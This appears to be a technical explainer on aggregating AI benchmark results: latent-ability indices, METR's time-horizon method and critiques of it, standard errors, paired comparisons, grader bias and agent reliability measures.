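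An extension from the summer of 2026 gives every model, and nine groups of people, four abilities. Each benchmark has a loading *a* for each ability θ, a difficulty *d*, and a guessing floor *c*, such as 0.25 for questions with four options:

$$\text{expected score} = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)}}$$

The researchers derived the four axes from the results and named each one based on the benchmarks that depended on it most. The fluid intelligence axis rests mainly on abstract puzzles. The scientific knowledge and reasoning axis rests mainly on chemistry, biology and hard mathematics, and the agentic capabilities axis on long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The legacy question answering axis consists mostly of old, largely saturated benchmarks.

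With four abilities instead of one, whether AI has overtaken people depends on the ability. On the scientific axis, the best models were above every human group, including committees of experts. On the agentic axis, they had just reached the level of a skilled generalist by late August 2026, and on fluid intelligence, human experts were still ahead. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores much better than the one-ability version.

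This approach relies much more on assumptions. Only 6% of the table has results, and without extra information, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and added a mild assumption that each new model in a family improves on the last. Because the analysis partly assumes improvement, a rising trend is weaker evidence of progress. Even with these assumptions, 4 of the 10 runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs models were about to pass every group on the agentic axis.

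The formula also adds the four abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If a benchmark has equal loadings on science and agentic work, a model with abilities of 2 and 0 gets the same expected score as one with 1 and 1. This can be badly wrong for real agent tasks, because knowing more chemistry doesn't help an agent that cannot operate the laboratory's software. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but their analysis was inconclusive.

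### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its own latent-ability scale, Progress Index v1, alongside version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The company intends the Intelligence Index for comparing current models and the Progress Index for comparing models released years apart. A continuous scale should avoid breaks like the one when version 5 came out and the open-weight gap suddenly widened.

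Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations, but does not give the formula, the list of evaluations or the rule for including models. Readers therefore cannot recalculate it as they can the Intelligence Index. One likely advantage of the Progress Index over the ECI is that Artificial Analysis runs its evaluations itself under standard conditions instead of collecting results from many sources.

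The company uses it in charts that compare countries, compare open models with proprietary ones, and track the price of reaching a given level of capability. The charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, so part of any rise may come from developers offering more expensive settings. Changing the effort setting alone moved Claude Opus 5.5 by 23 points on the Intelligence Index.

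### Changing difficulty, missing results and overlapping benchmarks

A latent-ability model can put old and new AI systems on the same scale only if each benchmark's difficulty stays the same. Difficulty can fall if answers leak, developers train on similar questions, or evaluators use better scaffolds. In Epoch AI's early data, Llama 2-70B had an ECI of 116.8 and scored 70% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. Llama 3.1-8B, released a year later, had a slightly lower ECI of 115.6 but scored 82%. The later model had been trained to follow instructions, which may explain part of the difference, but GSM8K may also have become easier for newer models of the same general ability.

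Such changes can distort the scale without changing the ranking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used abilities estimated from public benchmarks to measure how fast AI prices were falling for a given quality. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, roughly a halving. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the order of the models (correlation 0.998) but moved the price estimate by 0.49 log points. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the distances between models are right, and trends and forecasts depend on those distances.

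Missing results inflate a model's score when people leave them out because they are bad. Skipping easy benchmarks for strong models does little harm, because the formula allows for difficulty. Suppose six benchmarks, taken separately, would put a model's ability at 138, 141, 144, 146, 149 and 152, for a mean of 145. If the developer publishes only the best four, the mean rises to almost 148. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones. It also warns that developers of open-weight models may optimise more heavily for benchmarks, in which case the gap between open and proprietary models is larger than the ECI shows.

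The formula also treats benchmarks as independent evidence once it has accounted for ability. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any data. Overlap also makes the intervals too narrow. Entering every benchmark twice under different names would shrink them by about 30%. Overlap can be hard to spot from benchmark names. The eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed mostly reflected three factors: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm.

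Working with individual questions would solve the splitting problem, because the questions stay the same however someone groups them. It would also reveal which questions measure something other than the intended skill. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (September 2026) audits benchmarks question by question for this purpose. But many developers publish only total scores, so an index that needed individual answers would cover far fewer benchmarks.

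### Only partly a measure of agents

Many of the ECI's inputs are question sets rather than agent tasks. The three benchmarks Epoch AI uses to show what an ECI score means, GSM8K, the competition papers and FrontierMath, are all question sets. A model can therefore gain ECI points by getting better at mathematics without becoming less likely to lose track of a long task.

The agent results that do go into the index were produced under different conditions. Outside sources often use different scaffolds for different models on the same benchmark, and the formula has no term for the scaffold. The ECI also uses each model's best score on each benchmark, and those scores can come from settings that no user would run together. An evaluator fitting a similar latent-ability model to agents should treat each combination of model, scaffold and effort setting as a separate test-taker.

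Restricting the benchmarks to one domain gives a more specific measure. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Developers can also add private tests. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic combined internal and external benchmarks in this way when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview.

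A narrower index needs enough benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the models it covers. Epoch AI requires at least two scores between 5% and 95% in a domain before it gives a model a domain index. With only two scores, one faulty grader or unsuitable scaffold could distort half the evidence, so anyone building an index for agents alone should aim for more.

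## Expressing the aggregate in human working time

An ECI of 150 means little to readers who don't know how other models score, because Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the first version of their paper on METR's suite.

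Like a latent-ability model, the method combines results on tasks of different difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by people's completion times, while item response theory infers it from the agents' results.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR starts with how long each task takes a human, then runs the agent and records each run as a pass or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark by hand.

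METR splits a task's weight evenly among its runs, so running a task more often doesn't make it count more. It also reduces the weight of tasks from large families. If the agent attempts each task six times, each run weighs 1/6 when its task is the only one in its family and 1/18 when the family has nine tasks.

METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the Rasch model, to the agent's results:

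$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here *t* is the length of a task, *p* is the agent's predicted chance of passing it, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope. For a task of length *h*, the logarithm is 0 and *p* is 50%. METR fits *h* and β to the weighted passes and failures. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80% on the same curve.

The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. The formula therefore assumes that doubling the human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether the time goes from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

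### GPT-5's two horizons

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes (138 in its later tables). The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR's report on the model came out.

These two numbers determine the slope. An 80% chance of success means four successes for every failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings. The slope is therefore 1.386 / 2.45, or 0.565 per doubling.

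The curve also predicts how GPT-5 would do on tasks of other lengths. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, which is 1.81 doublings above the 50% horizon:

$$p(480) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.565 \times 1.81}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2.78} \approx 26\%$$

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
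| 16 hours | 17% |

An agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the midpoint of that decline. According to the curve, GPT-5 passes four in five tasks that take people 25 minutes and still passes about one in six that take them 16 hours.

The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, because it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved on much longer tasks. Extra successes on long tasks make the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length. If GPT-5's slope fell to 0.45 and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 80% horizon would drop from 25 to 16 minutes, even if it did as well as before on short tasks.

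Readers who want a reliable agent may prefer a 99% horizon, which would be about 29 seconds on GPT-5's curve. METR doesn't report it because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to faults in the tasks. If 1 in 50 tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would pass only 98%.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work without help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. METR leaves out exact agent times, which depend heavily on the company hosting the model and on the scaffold.

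People also disagree about whether the 50% means that the agent always passes half of the two-hour tasks and always fails the rest, or that it has an even chance on each one. Actual results fall between these two readings. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found the same pattern across models in their October 2026 reanalysis. Agents got the same result on every run of a task 83% of the time, compared with the about 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted probabilities were right. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than the 50% suggests.

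An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and horizons in other fields can be very different. The eight hours are also how long the work would take a newcomer, and someone who knows the project could do much more in that time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can grade.

Finally, a long task is more than a collection of short ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR uses "long task" to mean work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

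### From fifty minutes to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of leading models' horizons against release date, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, the horizon would pass one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

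Time horizons kept rising with later models, but the growth rate depended on which tasks were used, as became clear when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
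| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the enlarged one. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. Each new horizon in the table is within its old confidence interval, except that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which is just below. The individual changes are therefore unremarkable, but small shifts in opposite directions at the two ends of the trend made progress look noticeably faster.

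The next leading model was already close to the limit of the suite. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, compared with an earlier central estimate of about 14.5. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally. Modelling choices also matter more as a suite saturates. In the same week, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve away from extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026).

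METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The paper examined abilities that could speed up AI research. It added some tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. It also included a capability index called MCI and an appendix on the index's statistical model.

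Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months.

The two figures are roughly consistent with METR's earlier results. GPT-5 came out about 13 months before GPT-6 Astra and had a horizon of 214 minutes on the enlarged suite. Reaching 40 hours from there takes 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Starting from GPT-5's original estimate of 137 minutes would give a doubling every 3.1 months. This is only a rough check, since the suite has changed again and "about a working week" is imprecise.

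METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both say it showed one every four months, which makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like almost no change. Four months is close to METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2023, which was 4.3 months. The January estimate for models released since 2024 was 2.9 months. The new figure is between these two estimates, so it is hard to tell whether progress sped up during 2026.

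The horizon has nevertheless grown faster than at least one informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, roughly a working week.

### Tasks that need judgement

The new horizons describe work that a program can grade. This is also the easiest work to train models on, because the training process can reward correct answers automatically. By contrast, someone choosing a research direction may not know for months whether they chose well. If agents are much worse at this kind of work, a long horizon on coding tasks could overstate how much AI research they can do by themselves.

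METR therefore also tested work that needs judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR had already begun using such tasks in September. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research. The five tasks included a set of rated conceptual arguments and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest in training a small language model quickly.

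Models are improving at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had placed them "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The two accounts may differ only in how they treat a borderline result, and neither reports that a model produced a design METR's researchers would use.

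These results would be difficult to turn into a time horizon. If an agent fails every task in a set, its curve has no point at which success reaches 50%, so an evaluator can say only that the horizon is probably shorter than the shortest task. The grades also depend on the opinions of a few experts. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

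### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR fits its curve by assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a curve whose slope can vary, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

Where success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement can greatly lengthen the time horizon. For example, if agent A passes 50% of three-minute tasks and 45% of half-hour tasks, while agent B passes 55% and 50%, then A's horizon is 3 minutes and B's is 30. B's horizon is ten times as long, but B is only 5 percentage points better at either length. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

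To compare their method with METR's, they divided the 79 task families into five parts and predicted the results in each part from the other four. Their predictions were better than METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which were mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of those models, the new horizon estimate was outside METR's 95% confidence interval. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curve.

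The flat stretch therefore affects the history of the trend more than the horizons of current models, and even its effect on the history may be smaller than expected. Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled estimates of latent ability matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where its horizons are wrong in minutes.

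The longest tasks in the data take people 30 hours, and there could be other flat or steep stretches beyond that. This is a concern for the November results because they depend on longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between 40 and 80 hours, a small improvement could double the horizon.

METR had already conceded part of this criticism in its January note on limitations, where it wrote that a spline constrained to move in one direction would be better than the logistic curve. It had not used one partly because it wanted a method that was easy to understand, and partly because the 80% horizon had been something of an afterthought. METR was discussing the poor fit at the top and bottom of the curve, but a constrained spline would also deal with the flat stretch.

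Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR has found very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons, but the 80% figures could still be consistently too high or too low.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as exact, although it may be based on only one or two people's completion times, or on a guess. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis allowed for this uncertainty, which made the confidence intervals for models' time horizons 14% wider.

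A systematic error would have a much larger effect. The people METR hired might all have been unusually fast or slow. An error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes could then be anything from 60 minutes to more than five hours.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, the true horizons are all 2.3 times longer, but the ratios between them stay the same, and so does the doubling time. Agents would just reach any given horizon earlier, by a little over four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

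An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose METR used stronger programmers for its hardest tasks, and they worked twice as fast as the people who did the one-hour tasks. A rise in the horizon from 1 to 16 hours would be measured as four doublings. On a consistent human standard, the horizon would have risen to 32 hours, which is five doublings, so the true doubling time would be 20% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the necessary data.

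METR says its human completion times are probably longer than an expert would need in ordinary work, which would make the horizons too long. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody has shown that the two errors cancel.

Kwa and colleagues anticipated the distinction between level and trend, arguing that even if the horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, agents would in under a decade be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error equals about 23 months of progress at the original rate and 12 months at the current one. An error of that size matters less for a forecast over many years than for someone deciding whether today's agent can do an eight-hour task.

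### Extrapolating the trend

Even a reliably measured doubling time may not hold in the future. If the horizon reached 40 hours in September 2026 and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass 167 hours in the spring of 2027, at least a year and a half before the earliest date in the original forecast. Small differences in the assumed growth rate lead to very different dates.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which steepens until it becomes vertical. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where it will level off.

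Moss compared four growth curves using the enlarged suite. They fitted the data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts. METR's exponential is therefore a reasonable description, but the data don't rule out faster or slower growth. Anyone who uses the trend for planning should check whether the plan still makes sense under several growth curves.

### Using the method on other tasks

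An evaluator can calculate a time horizon for any suite that has human completion times, but should first check that those times predict which tasks agents find hard. In the general procedure Nguyen and Fithian describe, the evaluator estimates the tasks' difficulties and the agents' abilities from the results, as in a Rasch model, then plots difficulty against the logarithm of human time and fits a curve. An agent's horizon is the human time at which the difficulty on the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

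If the curve is flat or the points are widely scattered, human time is a poor unit for that suite. Nguyen and Fithian use a reference line on which difficulty rises by 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the logarithm of human time, which means that time accounts for half of the variation in difficulty. METR's software tasks meet this standard overall, but not within the range of tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to success.

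In that case, the evaluator can report the estimated abilities or look for a task property that predicts difficulty better. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need such a property, since the time a task takes a person may be a poor predictor of how hard it is for a robot.

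## Stating uncertainty and consistency

Repeating an evaluation with the same agent would give a different score, because the runs would go differently and a new set of tasks would be a little easier or harder. Similar tasks tend to fail together, which makes these differences larger. Using different suites or a different grader would also change the score. Formulas can estimate the errors from runs and tasks, but the effects of suites and graders mostly need separate checks.

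### Chance between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary by chance. They ran three coding models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each token. The best and worst of ten scores from the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer runs a suite once and reports a gain of two or three points, the gain may therefore be due to chance.

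Setting the temperature to 0 does not eliminate variation between runs. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, which often appear within the first few percent of a run's tokens and then lead the agent to take different actions. The setting can also change what the evaluator is measuring. In one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

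Results on single tasks vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, reports that one model's scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger population of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the agent's score on the sample and its score on the whole population. For a pass rate *p* on *n* unrelated tasks with one run each, it is

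$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%. If repeated runs of a task always agree, the second and third runs add no information, and the interval is about ±11 points. If the runs are independent, there are effectively 198 results, and the interval is ±6.5 points.

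Real agents fall between these extremes. To find out where, the evaluator averages the runs for each task, then divides the standard deviation of the 66 averages by the square root of 66 to get the standard error. If an agent passes 36 tasks every time, passes 12 in two runs out of three, and never passes the other 18, its score is also 67%, and the interval is about 10 points either way.

Running each task more times therefore reduces the variance of the average score only up to a point. In an example by Miller, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding tasks can reduce it.

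The usual formula also fails on small suites. An agent that passes 10 tasks out of 10 gets a standard error of zero, as if its success on every future task were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small test results with known true pass rates. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions even less often. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, or a Bayesian one. For 10 out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. For 44 out of 66, it is almost the same as the standard interval, so the choice matters most for small skill groups and for scores near 0 or 100%.

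### Tasks that fail together

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks in 25 families of four, and an agent always passes or fails a whole family. At a pass rate of 50%, the formula gives a standard error of 5 points. The suite contains only 25 independent results, so the correct standard error is 10 points.

Clustered standard errors account for an agent's tendency to pass or fail tasks in the same family together. For every pair of tasks in a family, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall mean, then adds these products to the variance. If the scores tend to move together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same school mathematics questions in several languages. In simulations by Bowyer and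 colleagues, even clustered intervals were too narrow when there was little data, and a Bayesian model of the families did better.

For a result without a simple formula, such as a time horizon, evaluators can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits the curve again after each round of sampling, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

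METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the 34 tasks with public descriptions and solutions reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the drop probably reflects the influence of a few tasks rather than contamination.

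### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents usually fail many of the same tasks, so the difference between their scores can be estimated more precisely than either score. Suppose agent A passes 120 of 200 tasks and agent B passes 108, which gives A a lead of 6 percentage points. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the lead is 9.7 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. Now suppose both agents passed 106 of the same tasks, A alone passed 14 and B alone passed 2. Calculating the standard error from the differences on each task narrows the interval to 3.8 points either way, which puts A clearly ahead.

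A paired comparison uses the difference between two agents' scores on each task, and it needs no extra runs when both agents have attempted the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) combines pairing with repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% have to differ by about 11 points before an ordinary comparison can separate them. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes much of the error due to the choice of tasks, so most of the remaining error is random variation between runs, which averaging can reduce.

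The error in a paired comparison depends on which two agents are compared, so pairing does not produce a single error bar for each agent on a leaderboard. Pairing also has limits when there are few tasks. METR expects comparisons between models to be somewhat more precise than estimates of a single model's time horizon, but still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

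Miller also gives a formula for how many tasks to use. In his example, an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models whose scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. Even with no chance variation between runs, the evaluator needs about 730 independent questions, and few agent suites are that large. (Miller's answer is 969, but his variance of 1/9 should be 1/12 at that correlation.)

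### Carrying the errors into a weighted average

If the errors in different suites are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is

$$SE(S) = \sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\, SE_g^2}$$

The table applies this to the four published results for Claude Opus 5.5 that make up half of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The errors are upper estimates if the tasks are unrelated, because the calculation treats repeated runs as always agreeing and FrontierCode's partial credit as pass or fail.

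| Evaluation | Tasks | Score | Standard error (points) | Weight | Error in the index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46% | 4.3 | 15% | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 59% | 5.9 | 15% | 0.88 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 61% | 7.7 | 10% | 0.77 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 |

Squaring the values in the last column, adding them and taking the square root gives a combined error of 1.35 points, or an interval of 2.6 points either way. With independent runs, the interval would be 1.4 points either way. The other five evaluations can only widen these intervals. Terminal-Bench-Science contributes the most error, so adding tasks there would improve the index's precision more than adding them to HLE-Diamond.

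Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57 at launch. A one-point lead is distinguishable from chance only if its standard error is below about half a point. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.35 points, a paired comparison can reach that precision only if the errors have a correlation above 0.93. The lead is therefore weak evidence that Opus would do better on other tasks of the same kinds. A reader who cares only about these exact tasks can ignore the error from choosing them, but the scores still vary by chance between runs.

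The calculation also treats the choice of suites as fixed. On these four, the gap ranges from a 4-point lead for Opus to an 11-point lead for Astra. If nine equally weighted suites had gaps as varied as these and were a random sample of possible suites, the overall gap would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Artificial Analysis did not choose its suites at random, so this is only a rough guide. A simpler check is to leave out each suite in turn and see whether the leader changes.

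### Errors that more data cannot remove

A faulty grader shifts the score in the same direction however many tasks there are. If a grader passes a share *f* of wrong solutions and fails a share *m* of correct ones, an agent with a true success rate of *p* gets a recorded rate of

$$(1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks (*p*), and the grader passes 5% of its failed attempts (*f*) and fails 10% of its successful ones (*m*). The recorded success rate is then 56%. Running ten times as many tasks would measure that 56% more precisely, but it wouldn't correct the grading error. To correct it, the evaluator can have people regrade a random sample of passes and failures, estimate *f* and *m*, and solve for *p*.

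If the same grader scores every agent, some of its error cancels when the agents are compared. For this reason, Artificial Analysis always assigns a given rubric check in AA-Briefcase to the same judge. It divides the checks among three language models from different developers because a judge may give higher scores to models from its own family, and that error does not cancel.

### Uncertain scores and inconsistent agents

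Uncertainty is a property of the measurement, and an evaluator can reduce it with more data. Inconsistency is a property of the agent, and more data only reveals it more clearly. Two agents can have the same average and differ greatly in consistency:

| Agent | Average | Succeeds three times in a row | Succeeds at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
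| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Always solves a third, never solves a third, and solves the rest half the time | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The last row resembles the pattern that METR found for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon.

A user who can't check the agent's work would prefer the agent in the top row, because its failures are predictable and the user can learn which tasks to give it. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the agent in the middle row is more useful, because it can keep trying.

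Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed pass^k. To estimate pass^k from *m* runs of a task with *c* successes, they calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in 8 out of 10 runs of a task, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 47%. The suite's result is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

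Bjarnason and colleagues found large gaps between the share of tasks an agent solves on an average attempt, at least once in five attempts, and in all five. DeepSWE-preview, run in the scaffold used to train it, scored 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5% respectively. Devstral-2, a stronger model run in their other scaffold, was more consistent, scoring 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

### Has reliability risen with accuracy?

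Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied consistency as one part of reliability. Their Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. They ran each task five times and used twelve measures:

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
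|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Same outcome; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness (3) | Accuracy after tool failures, changes in data formats, and rewording of the request |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether it is higher for successes than failures; a score that combines both |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule; how severe the violations are |

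Outcome consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures in five runs give 1, and four successes give 0.36. A mistake in the preprint's formula gave every task with mixed results a 0, so its consistency figures are too low.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

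However, reliability did rise with accuracy. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy over both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, and the correlation between them is 0.92. An increase of ten percentage points in accuracy goes with about 0.03 more reliability. It is hard to tell whether this gain is small, because most agents already score above 0.9 on robustness and have little room to improve. The relationship is looser on GAIA alone, where Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists one agent with 25.7% accuracy and another with 76.2%, both with a reliability of 0.82.

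Part of the overall correlation comes from the formulas. Predictability enters the total as 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports full confidence therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Consistency has a different problem, because an agent that always fails is also consistent. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than 10 of the other 14 agents.

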